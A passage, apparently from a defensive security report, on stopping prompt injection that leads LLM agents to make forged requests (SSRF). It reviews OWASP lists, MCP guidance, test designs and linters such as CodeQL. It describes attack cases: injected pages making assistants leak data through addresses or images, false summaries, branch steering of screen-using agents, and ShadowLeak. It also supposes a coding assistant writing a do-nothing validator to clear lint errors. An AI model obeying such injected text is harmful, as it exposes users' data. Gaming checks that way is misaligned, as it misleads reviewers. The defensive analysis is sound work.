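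| A public page redirects to the metadata service | Repeating the checks at the redirect; an egress rule | Checking only the first address |
| The page makes the model search the documents and open the attacker's site with the findings in the address | Opening only links that the employee pasted; keeping documents out of the session | Checking that the address is public |
| The page makes the model give a false summary | None of these controls | All of them |

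Allowing the assistant to open only pasted links does not stop every leak, because injected text can still make it put an image in its reply with private data in the image's address. To prevent this, the interface must refuse to load outside images, or the session that reads the page must have no access to the documents. CaMeL meets the second condition when the user only asks for a summary of a link, because its program gives the quarantined model only the page.

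Controls on requests don't stop a false summary, because it involves no forbidden request. A page about a software product might tell the model to report that the product has no known security flaws. The assistant opens the right page, sends nothing out and writes the summary its user asked for. CaMeL doesn't prevent this either, because its quarantined model writes the summary from the attacker's page. Showing the passages behind each claim would help an employee who checks them, but the attacker may have written those passages too.

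### General browsing without a short allow-list

Developers can adapt the safe fetch for a research assistant, which has to open sites that nobody could list beforehand, by removing the allow-list of hosts and keeping every other check. OWASP warns against deny-lists because attackers can write a forbidden address in many ways, but that warning applies mainly to comparisons of text. Once DNS has resolved a name to a numeric address, the code can check that address against a published set of reserved ranges, however the attacker wrote it. An egress rule can make the same check. The company must also block requests to any internal service that has a public address.

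These checks protect the internal network but still allow data to leak to any public site. Meta's design for a browsing assistant limits such leaks by running it in a sandboxed browser without the user's logged-in sessions and giving it little private information beyond the user's request. The request itself can be sensitive, for example when someone asks about an illness, and Meta suggests telling users how the assistant might share their data.

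An assistant that must both browse and use private accounts is harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner's programs have to cover the different things the screen might show, so they averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

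They also remained vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice, which the agent's program already has a step for dismissing. The agent then clicks the advertisement and arrives at the attacker's site without departing from its plan. A policy on individual tools helps little, because the effect of "click at this point on the screen" depends on what is displayed there. Foerster and colleagues tested defenses that compare the agent's reading of the page with the page's underlying code and with a second model's reading, and designed attacks to defeat each.

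### User confirmation

Meta's rule and many products rely on a person to approve actions that would otherwise be too risky. Meta acknowledges that this fails when a user is "blindly confirming" a warning. Programmers who approve hundreds of requests face the same problem, and OpenAI has a similar concern about showing too many link warnings. Repeated attempts are more dangerous when users approve requests out of habit, because the attacker needs only one careless approval.

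Developers can reduce the number of approval prompts by reserving them for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. The other controls should refuse a request to the metadata service outright, because no user has a good reason to approve it. Each prompt should display the actual recipient and content rather than a description written by the model, which injected text can make misleading.

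Even an attentive user can't judge some requests. In ShadowLeak, the employee's details were encoded in Base64 and would have looked like an ordinary string of letters in a web address. The user would have no practical way to know what the address contained, so asking for approval would shift the blame to the user without protecting the data.

Some vendors now use a classifier to make most of these decisions. According to Willison's posts tagged "lethal-trifecta", Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans in 2026. A classifier avoids the fatigue that people develop when reviewing repeated requests, but injected text may manipulate both the classifier and the agent. If the classifier wrongly approves an action, the sandbox can reduce the damage by limiting which files and network addresses the agent can reach.

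## Security checklists

Developers rarely test for a flaw they have never heard of, which may explain the incomplete fixes in LibreChat and markdownify-mcp. Checklists help by listing the ways other software has failed.

A checklist item can take a different form at each stage of a project. Suppose a team is building a link-fetching tool and wants to avoid redirects that lead to internal machines. During design, the item is a question about whether the tool needs to follow redirects at all. During code review, it is an instruction to find the line that repeats the address check after each redirect. Before release, it is a condition that the team ships the tool only if a redirect to an internal address fails in a test. Jha, in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, recommends OWASP's list for design reviews, release decisions, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.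 Jha concedes that the list is not comprehensive, but values it for turning vague worries about AI into something a team can discuss in a planning meeting.

### OWASP's lists for AI applications

OWASP publishes several lists called "Top 10", and the year in a title often differs from the year of publication. OWASP (2024) released its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* on 18 November 2024, after two versions in 2023. Prompt injection is first on the list. Contributors chose the entries through brainstorming, votes and feedback from practitioners.

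In its entry on prompt injection, OWASP warns that there may be no foolproof way to prevent it and gives seven measures to limit the damage. The first is to put limits in the developer's instructions and tell the model to ignore attempts to change them, but this kind of protection failed on Llama 3.3 70B in TicketOracle. Another is to mark untrusted content clearly, a kind of protection that failed against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks. Three other measures are stronger because ordinary code or a person enforces them: checking the format of the model's output, restricting its privileges and requiring approval for high-risk actions. OWASP does not rank the seven, so a team that follows them in order starts with one of the weakest.

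OWASP (2026) published the next edition on 3 August 2026. According to OWASP, its contributors compared their judgement with thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection stayed first, although Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that the incident data contained relatively few cases of it. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", apparently meaning that existing defences prevent many incidents. It may also be that victims fail to notice attacks or that attackers rarely try them. The top ranking therefore depends more on expert judgement than on the incident record.

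A less prominent change, the lower ranking of output handling, matters more for forged requests. OWASP (2023) ranked "Insecure Output Handling" second and named SSRF among its possible consequences. The category, now called "Improper Output Handling", was fifth in the 2025 edition and is tenth in the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. "Excessive Agency", which covers giving a model too many tools or permissions, rose from sixth to third. The new order is defensible because limiting an agent's permissions can also contain a forged request, but a team that addresses only the first few entries may never check what the model passes to other software.

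OWASP (2025) released a separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 9 December 2025. Its first entry, Agent Goal Hijack, covers hidden prompts that turn assistants into what OWASP calls "silent exfiltration engines". The second is Tool Misuse and Exploitation. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes it as agents misusing legitimate tools, with results that include data theft and unsafe operations. A forged request through a page-reading tool fits that description well, but a developer would not know from the entry's name to check network addresses.

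### SSRF in OWASP's web Top 10

OWASP's older list covers web applications in general. OWASP added SSRF in tenth place in 2021 because practitioners had ranked it first in a survey, although it was found in only 2.72% of tested applications on average. OWASP already hoped to fold such narrow entries into larger categories later.

According to SecurityWeek's *Two New Web Application Risk Categories Added to OWASP Top 10*, the near-final draft of the 2025 edition, from November 2025, moved SSRF from its own lower-ranked category into Broken Access Control, the first entry.

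David Bader, quoted in *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk* (2025), approves of the change because he thinks it reflects how attacks happen. The change also makes sense technically, since the server acts as a confused deputy. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) objects that the list is moving from specific vulnerabilities to "very broad catch-all terms".

NVISO's objection matters more for a checklist. A reviewer who reads "broken access control" will probably check whether one customer can open another's order, but may not think to check which machines the server can contact. OWASP still has separate SSRF guidance for developers, including an item in its *Top Ten Proactive Controls 2024*, but a reviewer has to know to look for it.

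### The cheat sheets

OWASP's *Server-Side Request Forgery Prevention Cheat Sheet* gives different checks for applications that contact only known destinations and those that must be able to reach any outside address. It was written for conventional web applications, and its checks don't depend on who or what supplies the address.

OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* attributes prompt injection to models processing instructions and data together. The main impacts include data theft and unauthorised actions through connected tools. Server-side request forgery is one of those actions, but developers have to make that connection themselves.

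OWASP's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet* recommends giving agents the fewest tools they need, treating all outside data as untrusted and validating the agent's output before acting on it. It supplies sample code for many of its recommendations but none for checking where a request goes. To detect data theft, one sample flags any output that contains both a web address and a word such as "base64" or "password". This check could easily have missed ShadowLeak, whose web address contained an employee's details encoded in Base64, because encoded text does not normally include the word "base64".

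### Guidance for the Model Context Protocol

Like many standards documents, the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses "MUST" for absolute requirements and "SHOULD" for those that developers may set aside with good reason. Its section on SSRF covers private addresses, redirects, DNS rebinding and egress proxies. It warns developers not to write their own code for recognising private addresses, because attackers can encode an address in forms that such code misses. LibreChat's hexadecimal flaw was an example.

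However, the section deals mainly with OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an account without receiving the password. Before logging in, an MCP client (the part of an application that connects to MCP servers) fetches several addresses that the server supplies, and a malicious server can supply internal ones. The section does not cover MCP servers with tools that open links chosen by a model, which was the problem with MarkItDown's server.

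Its wording is also weaker than it first appears. Clients that run on a server "MUST consider" SSRF and adopt appropriate protections, but they only "SHOULD" block private addresses and check redirects. An auditor can't readily test whether a developer has considered SSRF.

OWASP published *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* on 4 November 2025. Its summary lists prompt injection and three related risks but not SSRF. In February 2026, OWASP published a guide for people who build MCP servers. According to Cyber Compliance Watch, that guide treats the servers as high-risk and prohibits token passthrough. OWASP is also preparing an MCP Top 10, which Nordic APIs' *Guide to the OWASP MCP Top 10* describes as a working draft.

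The most testable document on both attacks is *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a single-author draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. Syed reasons that anyone who can influence what a model reads can influence its tool calls, so an MCP server must treat every value in a tool call as untrusted. The server must also check the resolved IP address when it connects, and again after any redirect it follows.

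Anyone may submit such a draft, and this one has no official standing. It expires on 3 December 2026 and would not become a binding standard even if the IETF published it in its intended category, "informational". Syed also develops the scanner that the draft describes, and has tested it only on servers built for the purpose. The draft's claim that MCP has no binding security requirements is wrong, or at least out of date. MCP's guidance uses "MUST" many times, including in a ban on accepting access tokens issued for another service.

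### What the documents require

The table compares the documents on five controls. "Should" and "must" are the documents' own words, while "yes" means OWASP recommends the control without using either word.

| Document | Address validation | Redirect checks | Egress control | Least privilege | Model output as untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM Top 10 2025, prompt injection entry | No | No | No | Yes | Partly: check its format |
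| OWASP web Top 10 2021, SSRF entry | Yes | Yes: disable redirects | Yes | No | No |
| OWASP AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MCP Security Best Practices | Should, for OAuth addresses | Should, for OAuth addresses | Should consider | Should | No |
| Syed's draft | Must | Must, if the server follows redirects | Should | Must for file tools, otherwise should | Must |

OWASP's AI guidance and its SSRF guidance barely overlap. A team would need both to cover all five controls, and would still have to recognize on its own that a model can supply the address the server requests.

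### How separate items miss the combined attack

Web Reference's *Security and Prompt Injection*, a checklist for developers of chat applications, lists prompt injection and SSRF in separate rows without connecting them. One row covers malicious text in a web page and recommends cleaning the text and not acting on it automatically. The other covers SSRF, which it describes as a user supplying an address that makes the server fetch internal data.

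Suppose a reviewer applies that second row to a shop's chatbot that has no field for web addresses. The reviewer may correctly record that customers cannot supply an address. But the chatbot's page-opening tool takes its address from the model, which may have copied it from a product review. Both rows appear complete, even though an attacker can still plant an address in a review and get the tool to open it.

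The division between AI and web security checklists often follows the way companies organise their work. One team may manage the prompts and use an AI checklist, while another manages the servers and uses a web checklist. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) separates traditional threats that AI makes worse from new kinds of attack. This classification is sensible, but a forged request that begins with injected text belongs in both categories.

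A better item would require reviewers to list every value a model can pass to other software and state what would happen if an attacker chose it. This would cover database queries and file names as well as web addresses. It would also have applied to the Gemini CLI repository, where the dangerous value was the new text of an issue.

### Three tests for a link-fetching tool

"Treat model output as untrusted" is good advice but a poor checklist item, because two reviewers could disagree about whether a tool complies. MCP Security Standard's *MCP-NET-01 — URL Validation and SSRF Mitigation*, part of an early set of controls (version 0.1.0), has a more useful format, with a requirement, a list of the evidence a developer must provide, and a test in which the server must refuse the metadata service's address. The test would catch a server with no address check, but a server that checks only the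 text of an address could pass and still be vulnerable.

When a tool opens links pasted by a user, the address in the tool call is the untrusted output. A tester should send tool calls directly to the application's code. A test that goes through the model could miss a flaw in that code, because the model might refuse to pass on the address, as most models did under TicketOracle's hardened prompt.

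The tester needs two small servers that record every request. One has an internal address that the tool must never reach, and the other is public. The three tests are:

1. **Internal address.** The tester gives the tool a public host name whose DNS entry contains the internal server's address. The tool passes if the internal server records no request. It fails if a request arrives, even when the tool returns only an error.
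2. **Redirect.** The tester gives the tool a page on the public server that redirects to the internal one. The tool passes if the public server records a request and the internal server does not.
3. **Added data.** The user's message contains a link to the public server, and the tester sends a tool call for the same link with a made-up code added to the end. The tool passes if no request containing the code reaches the public server.

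The tester should first confirm that the tool can open an ordinary page, because a broken tool would pass the first and third tests. Syed's scanner also makes a harmless request for comparison. If the tool has an allow-list, the tester should add both test host names to it in the test environment. Otherwise the tool may refuse the first address immediately and never run the later checks.

A post on DEV Community, a site for programmers, adds that the tool's log should show that the tool classified and refused the address before any password, cookie or cloud role was exposed. This helps a reviewer tell a deliberate refusal from a request that failed by chance, for instance because the internal server was switched off.

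These tests miss some attacks, such as DNS rebinding, which requires a fourth test with a name server that changes its answer between look-ups. The third test does not suit a research assistant, which has to open links that its user never pasted. Even so, a team can run all three automatically before each release, and one of them will fail if a later change removes a check.

### Publication and adoption

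OWASP reported more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 LLM list in its first 48 hours. That shows interest, but it doesn't measure how many people read the list or changed their code because of it.

References in other organisations' documents are somewhat better evidence. Salesforce's *Prompt Injection Mitigation Resources* links to OWASP's page on prompt injection, alongside articles on writing prompts. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, includes the agentic list in its AI governance framework (FINOS, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026) links the web list to a catalogue of controls that companies use for audits. It connects Broken Access Control, which now includes SSRF, to controls as general as continuous monitoring, which a company could demonstrate to an auditor without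 testing a link-fetching tool.

*OWASP Top 10*, by the software company WSO2, maps each category of the 2025 web list to a section of WSO2's secure coding guide, with separate instructions for Java and Go programmers. This is good evidence that WSO2 has turned the list into rules for its developers, but it does not show that the developers follow them.

The strongest evidence, though mixed, is in code. According to Zeph's *MCP Security*, the agent project resolves host names before connecting to an MCP server and blocks those that lead to private addresses. MCP's guidance recommends the same kind of check, but Zeph's developers may have arrived at it independently.

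CraftedSignal's *CVE-2026-45609* describes a security library for MCP that left out the SSRF protections in MCP's own guidance. Billieres reports that MCP's official Python and TypeScript toolkits also fetched OAuth addresses unsafely, so applications built on them were exposed when they connected to a malicious server. Developers who used those toolkits could have read the guidance and still shipped the flaw, because it was in code they hadn't written.

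None of this evidence shows how many teams use the lists or whether buyers require them in contracts. A contract that required only compliance with "the OWASP Top 10" would be ambiguous, because a supplier could choose the web list and ignore the ones for LLMs and agents.

### Completion and security

Critics argue that checklists reward completion over security. An unsigned guide for engineering teams, *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), says that people often read the LLM list as "a compliance artefact rather than an engineering backlog". A manager can count ticked boxes more easily than attacks that did not happen, so a busy team has a reason to interpret each item generously. For example, a team can tick "OWASP LLM risks reviewed for feature scope", an item in Web Reference's sample checklist, after a meeting that leads to no changes.

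An error in OWASP's sample code shows that a ticked checklist item doesn't guarantee a working control. In the copy of the *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet* hosted by Y-Security, one example sorts an agent's actions into low, medium, high and critical risk, and is supposed to approve low-risk actions automatically and send the rest to a person. But the code compares the names of the levels as text, and "critical" and "high" come before "low" in the alphabet. It would therefore approve money transfers and database deletions without asking anyone, while holding back medium-risk file edits. A team that copied this code might tick "human approval for high-risk actions" in good faith, but testing it with a money transfer would reveal the mistake.

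The objection is therefore strongest against items that record an activity, such as a review, and weakest against items that require a result. It also doesn't show that teams would do better without a list, since the developers who left redirects unchecked had no checklist item to tick. The web developer akulakov, who has more than 20 years' experience, argues in *OWASP just published an AI agent security cheat sheet. Good* that the cheat sheet contains little that is new but gives the industry a shared baseline, so each team doesn't have to work out the same precautions for itself.

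Checklists suit SSRF better than prompt injection, because an item such as "the model resists prompt injection" has no reliable pass-or-fail test. Teams can still write useful prompt injection items that test what the agent could reach after a successful attack. Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* similarly advises choosing controls based on what a system can do, and warns that none of the OWASP lists guarantees a secure agent.

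## Linters and static analysis

A linter reads source code without running it and reports suspicious patterns. A team can run it on every change without relying on anyone to remember a checklist, but it reports only what its rules describe. Rules for prompt injection usually examine what goes into the model, and rules for server-side request forgery usually examine addresses that come from a user. Both can miss an attack in which injected text causes the model to output the address that the server requests.

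### Two flaws in a nine-line program

Suppose the shop's chatbot lets customers choose the tone of its replies. This pseudocode handles one message:

```
1  tone = request.field("tone")
2  question = request.field("message")
3  reviews = database.get_reviews(request.field("product"))
4  system = "Answer questions about our products in a " + tone + " tone."
5  reply = ask_model(system, question, reviews, tools=[open_page])
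6  if reply is a call to open_page:
7      page = fetch(reply.url)
8      reply = ask_model(system, question, page)
9  return reply.text
```

On line 4, text from the customer becomes part of the developer's instructions. On line 7, the server fetches whatever address the model supplies, which may be an internal address that the model copied from a review.

The simplest linter rule is a pattern rule, which looks for code with a given structure. For example, a rule might report every system prompt that the program assembles from parts. It would report line 4, but it would still do so if "tone" were a fixed word the developer had set elsewhere.

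Taint analysis traces untrusted data through the code. The author of the rule specifies four things:

- **Source:** a place where untrusted data enters, such as the request fields on lines 1 and 2.
- **Path:** the steps by which data spreads. When line 4 joins "tone" to other text, "system" becomes tainted too.
- **Sink:** an operation where the data can do harm, such as the first argument of "ask_model".
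- **Sanitiser:** a check or conversion after which the tool regards the data as safe.

Taint analysis reports any path from a source to a sink that does not pass through a sanitiser. If the developer adds a line that rejects every tone except "friendly" and "formal", taint analysis can drop the alert, but the pattern rule still reports line 4.

### CodeQL's prompt-injection queries

CodeQL is the analysis engine behind GitHub's code scanning, and its rules are called queries. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.1 (2026-02-05)* (2026) lists CodeQL's first query for prompt injection, an experimental one for Python. The same release added descriptions of OpenAI's "openai" and "agents" libraries, which CodeQL needs to identify which function arguments are prompts. The developer mbaluda (2026) proposed the query on 9 January, in a pull request whose commits go back to 12 December 2025.

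Code scanning runs the default query suite. Teams can switch to an extended suite, whose extra queries have "slightly lower precision and severity", according to GitHub's *CodeQL query help for JavaScript and TypeScript*. Experimental queries run only if a team adds them.

Five months later, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026-07-08)* (2026) added the default suite's first prompt-injection query, which reports user-provided values that reach a system prompt in JavaScript and TypeScript code. The query also covers tool descriptions, which the application copies into the context as the developer's own words. GitHub's *System prompt injection* rates the query's precision as high and its severity as 7.8. GitHub automatically deploys each new CodeQL version to code scanning on github.com, so projects there that already used the default suite got the check without any changes.

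Python developers have had to wait longer. In June 2026, BazookaMusic (2026), who developed the JavaScript queries, proposed replacing the experimental Python query with two that match the JavaScript ones, in *Prompt injection detection for python*. The pull request was still open in mid-July. GitHub's notes on the next three releases do not mention the change, nor does its post announcing version 2.26.4 on 3 September (GitHub, 2026).

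| Query | Status | In the default suite |
|---|---|---|
| Python, any prompt | Experimental since February 2026 | No |
| JavaScript and TypeScript, system prompt | Released in July 2026 | Yes |
| JavaScript and TypeScript, user prompt | Developed alongside the system-prompt query | No |
| Python, system prompt | Proposed in June 2026 | Would be |
| Python, user prompt | Proposed in June 2026 | Would not be |

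### User data in a system prompt and in a user prompt

A user prompt is meant to carry the user's words, so a query that reports every flow from a request into a user prompt will flag nearly every chatbot, including those that work as intended. User text in a system prompt is more likely to be a mistake, because that prompt is supposed to contain the developer's instructions. For this reason, BazookaMusic (2026), in *[Javascript] Prompt Injection queries* calls the system prompt the better signal and gives the user-prompt query a low precision rating that keeps it out of every standard suite.

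This choice leaves out the textbook case of prompt injection. The documentation for the user-prompt query shows a program that puts "Summarize the following topic:" in front of whatever the user typed, nearly the same as Willison's translation service. The default query does not report it because the text goes into a user message. Version 2.26.0 also moved OpenAI's older completion interface to the user-prompt query. That interface takes a single string with no roles, so a program that joins instructions and user text there also produces no alert by default.

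The default query checks only whether untrusted input can reach the part of the prompt reserved for the developer, so a clean result is weak evidence that an application resists injection.

GitHub recommends two repairs. The weaker one is to move the customer's text into a user message, which GitHub says the model treats as user content and not as a trusted instruction. Training encourages this behavior but does not guarantee it. The alert disappears because the text no longer reaches the sink, but a hostile "tone" may still change the reply. The stronger repair is to accept only values on a fixed list, so an attacker cannot insert their own text. Where there are only a few legitimate values, as with tones or languages, developers have little reason to choose the weaker repair.

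The choice of sanitisers raises a similar problem. OpenAI's guardrails library checks a prompt before the model receives it. BazookaMusic does not count it as a sanitiser for system prompts, because its verdicts are not deterministic. It does count as one in the user-prompt query, although BazookaMusic concedes that a developer could misconfigure the library or use a check unrelated to the attack. A team can therefore silence that query's alert by adding the kind of filter that Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks usually bypassed.

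### The flow from the model to the request

A prompt-injection query that covers system prompts would report the path from line 1 to line 5. An ordinary SSRF query would examine the fetch on line 7, but the address there comes from "reply", which is the output of "ask_model". What happens next depends on how the tool treats that function:

1. It may assume that nothing dangerous comes out. It then reports nothing on line 7.
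2. It may assume that tainted input produces tainted output. It then reports line 7, because the customer's question went in. But it would miss an email assistant whose only untrusted input is retrieved mail, unless the mail also counts as a source.
3. It may treat all model output as untrusted. It then reports line 7 whatever went in.

The third option matches the advice to assume that an attacker writes every tool call. It also produces the most alerts, because it treats every argument of every tool as tainted. The developer then has to tell the analyzer which checks make an argument safe.

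The changes GitHub listed for CodeQL 2.24.1 and 2.26.0 add prompts as sinks, but none makes a model's reply a source for the SSRF queries. Teams can fill this gap themselves, since CodeQL accepts custom descriptions of sources and sinks. In August, GitHub (2026) let JavaScript projects attach such a description to a particular file's exports. A team that sends all its model calls through one file could declare the replies untrusted, and the existing SSRF query could then follow them to the fetch. GitHub also extended an optional setting that treats data returned by outside servers as untrusted, but it gave cross-site scripting as its example and did not mention language models.

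Some other tools do start from the model's output. AWS's *October 2025 change log* (2025) describes a Python detector for programs that process or display a model's text without enough validation. It predates CodeQL's first prompt-injection query by four months. AWS mainly mentions malicious code and scripts, so it is unclear whether an internal web address would trigger the detector. Snyk (2026) announced in August that its scanner follows data through LangChain in Python and flags unsafe handling, but did not specify which flows it reports. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites TaintP2X, a research detector for what its paper's title calls "prompt-to-anything injection".

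### Retrieved text as a source

Strangers wrote the reviews on line 3, but many rules treat them as trusted because they come from the shop's own database.

A tool can handle this by treating everything read from storage as tainted. Snyk's August update does so for Java programs that use Spring Data, a common database library, so its SSRF findings can begin with a stored value. But the database also holds data the company wrote itself, such as product names, and the tool may not be able to distinguish it from untrusted data.

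A tool can also follow text from the request that first delivered it, through the database, to the prompt. BazookaMusic's trial of the Python queries included such a case in PostHog, an open-source analytics product. PostHog receives transcripts of user interviews from an outside service, stores them, and later puts their summaries in a prompt. An interviewee could in principle inject an instruction by speaking it aloud. CodeQL traced this path because the code that receives the transcript and the code that builds the prompt are in the same project. If an assistant reads a web page that it did not store, there is no earlier request to follow, so the tool has to treat the fetch itself as the source.

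### The ESLint plugin for Vercel's AI toolkit

ESLint is a widely used JavaScript linter that programmers can extend with plugins. Ofri Peretz wrote one for the Vercel AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. According to Pkg Stats' *eslint-plugin-vercel-ai-security*, it has 19 rules, all of which analyze the structure of the code. The rules cover both data entering the model and output leaving it. One reports model output that goes straight to a dangerous function, another reports retrieved documents that enter a prompt without validation, and a third reports tools that return raw data from a database or an outside service.

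A forged request could still get past the plugin. Peretz's *Your Vercel AI SDK App vs the OWASP LLM Top 10* lists code execution, database queries and page HTML as the dangerous destinations for model output, but not web requests. Another rule requires every tool to have a schema for its arguments. A schema can restrict an argument to well-formed web addresses, but an internal address can also be well-formed. The rule requiring a person's confirmation applies to destructive tools, such as those that delete or transfer something, and a tool that opens web pages does not look destructive.

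Peretz's rule for prompts is satisfied when the user's text passes through a validation step, but he concedes that the linter "can't prove your validator defeats injection". A function called "validateInput" that returned its argument unchanged might therefore clear the alert. The plugin words its messages so that coding assistants can apply the suggested fix, and an assistant told to remove all errors could easily write such a function.

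He maps the plugin's rules to eight of the ten categories in OWASP's LLM list and openly excludes supply-chain attacks and data poisoning, because neither appears as a pattern in the application's code. Even the figure of eight overstates the coverage. For misinformation, for example, the plugin checks that the program validates output before displaying it, but a linter can't determine whether that validation recognises a false statement.

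### Lintai

Lintai, an experimental tool described on PyPI, combines a linter with a language model. It finds calls to AI libraries in Python code, works out which functions lead to those calls, and sends the functions' source code to an outside model to assess the risk. Developers can cap the number of requests and the cost. Taint tracking is planned but not yet implemented.

A model can use clues that a fixed rule would ignore, such as a comment explaining that a value comes from a customer. But its results may change from one run to the next, and the team has to send its source code to another company. The model is itself vulnerable to prompt injection, because a file under review may contain text addressed to it, which is a concern for anyone who scans code written by strangers.

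Lintai's sample report shows how easily advice about SQL injection can be misapplied to prompt injection. It flags user text in a prompt and recommends wrapping the variable in a function that escapes braces. Braces have a special meaning in template software, but a malicious instruction in plain English contains none, so escaping them would leave it unchanged.

### Treating the model as a connection between tools

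*How I Built a Static Analyzer for Prompt Injection* (Krishnegowda, 2026) begins with the problem that agent code often contains no path to trace. An email assistant may have one tool that reads mail and another that sends it, but no line of code passes the output of the first to the second, because the model makes that connection while the program runs.

His tool, agentic-guard, assumes that the model can connect any two tools in the same agent. It works in four steps:

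1. It finds the definition of each agent in Python files and notebooks, and lists the agent's tools.
2. It compares each tool's name and description with a list of known kinds. Reading email counts as a source and sending email as a sink.
3. It looks for a point where a person must approve the action. Such a gate plays the part of a sanitiser.
4. If an agent has a source and a sink but no gate, it raises an alert. The severity depends on how powerful the sink is and whether its effect can be undone.

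A second rule flags system prompts that the program builds at runtime. For the first kind of alert, Krishnegowda recommends adding an approval gate or splitting the agent in two. Neither is a complete fix, because people approve requests out of habit, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how an instruction can pass from one agent to another inside a summary.

This is close to an automated check for Willison's lethal trifecta, and it suits the problem better than tracing strings. However, a tool that opens web pages is both a source and a sink, and Krishnegowda's examples list web search only as a source. TicketOracle's assistant had a single fetching tool, so a rule that requires two separate tools could pass it as safe.

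The other weakness is that agentic-guard relies on tool names. Krishnegowda acknowledges that it misses a tool called "process" that secretly sends email. He defends the approach by arguing that models also choose tools by their names and descriptions, so the tools in working agents tend to have descriptive names. He plans to add a rule that checks the code inside each tool for calls that send email, run commands or make web requests.

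| Tool | Method | Model output reaching a dangerous operation | Retrieved text as untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL's prompt-injection queries | Taint analysis | No | In some cases, as with PostHog |
| ESLint plugin | Pattern rules | Yes, for code, SQL and page HTML | Yes, for stored documents |
| Lintai | Code structure and a model's judgement | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
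| agentic-guard | Inference from tool names | Yes, for tools it recognises as sinks | Yes, for tools it recognises as sources |

### Semgrep rules, workflow scanners and MCP scanners

Semgrep is a general scanner whose rules are short text files that resemble the code they describe. A rule can match a pattern or define sources and sinks for taint analysis. Semgrep's coverage of AI applications therefore depends on which rules a team loads. A team could write a rule that treats the output of "ask_model" as a source and "fetch" as a sink. Writing such a rule would take an afternoon at most for the nine-line program, but is harder for a large application that calls models in many ways.

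Workflow scanners read the files that define automated build jobs. CodeQL has queries for GitHub Actions that look for untrusted text in commands and for jobs that run untrusted code. These queries are not enough to catch PromptPwnd. Google had already guarded the Gemini CLI job against command injection, so only a rule that treats the prompt as a sink would have flagged the job.

Improvements to the older checks still help, because PromptPwnd also requires the attacker to be able to start the job. Many jobs guard against this by checking who opened the pull request. Such a guard looks correct in the file but gives no protection when the event that starts the job does not supply the name being checked. CodeQL stopped accepting the guard in such cases in version 2.26.4.

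MCP scanners examine a server, not the application that uses it. Some read the server's code, and others send it test requests. Syed's scanner sends test requests, so it can observe an actual forged request, which scanners that read code can only predict. Neither kind can determine whether injected text will reach the server, because that depends on what else the application connects to the same model.

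### False alarms

Two measures describe a scanner's accuracy. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real flaws that it reports:

precision = true alerts / (true alerts + false alarms)

recall = true alerts / (true alerts + missed flaws)

The most detailed precision figures come from BazookaMusic's trial of the proposed Python queries on open-source projects. The queries raised 86 alerts. Claude Opus, a language model, read the code behind each one and judged 84 true and one false. It classed the last as a "concern", meaning the flow was real but a check made an attack implausible. Counting the concern as correct gives a precision of 85/86, or 98.8%.

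In the 98.8% figure, an alert counts as "true" if untrusted text really reaches a prompt, whether or not anyone could do harm with it. Seventeen of the alerts come from one research assistant and begin at the same web request, where users type the question they want researched. The product would not work unless that question entered the prompts. The 98.8% therefore measures how well CodeQL traces data. For the user-prompt query, it gives almost no indication of how many alerts a developer should act on, so the low precision rating remains sensible.

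The system-prompt query raised only three alerts in two projects, too few to support a conclusion. Two were true positives, and both were in NewsBlur, a news reader that inserts a user's description of what to look for into its system prompt. If the classifier only sorts that user's own stories, the user gains little by attacking it. The third alert, the "concern", is listed as a false alarm in BazookaMusic's own summary but as correct in the detailed table, so precision is either two out of three or three out of three. Even if all three alerts were correct and independent, the true precision could be as low as about 37% at 95% confidence.

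The one alert judged plainly false arose because CodeQL confused two classes named "GPT". In the case of the "concern", the project restricted the value with a regular expression in Pydantic, a validation library, but CodeQL did not recognise this as a sanitiser. BazookaMusic decided against adding an exception for Pydantic because other libraries perform the same check in other ways.

Krishnegowda scanned nine open-source collections of agent code, including LangChain's, and inspected each finding. He reports that false alarms came mainly from prompts with fixed content that look variable because a program tidies them or loads them from a file. He had not yet measured precision or recall but planned to do so on a labelled set of examples. Peretz's plugin has 200 tests that exercise more than 98% of its lines, but they don't measure how often its rules are right about other people's code.

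In Oliveira and Fiser's survey of MCP servers, only about one in 24 suspected flaws was exploitable. With that many false alarms, a team may well stop reading the reports.

### Missed flaws

Reviewing a tool's alerts can't measure its recall, because the flaws it missed produced no alerts. CodeQL's release notes give some idea of what it has missed, since each improvement they list fixes a former gap.

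CodeQL 2.26.4 began tracing tainted data through two common ways of adding items to a Python list, in addition to a third it already followed. Chat programs often store the conversation as a list of messages, so earlier versions could lose track of a user's text if the programmer added it in either of the two newly covered ways.

The SSRF queries also had a gap. According to GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.1 (2026-07-15)* (2026), the Java query had recognised an address given to Spring's web client when the program created the client, but not one supplied later through the client's "uri" method. The query could therefore miss a forged request even in a program with no AI that passed the user's address directly to the fetch.

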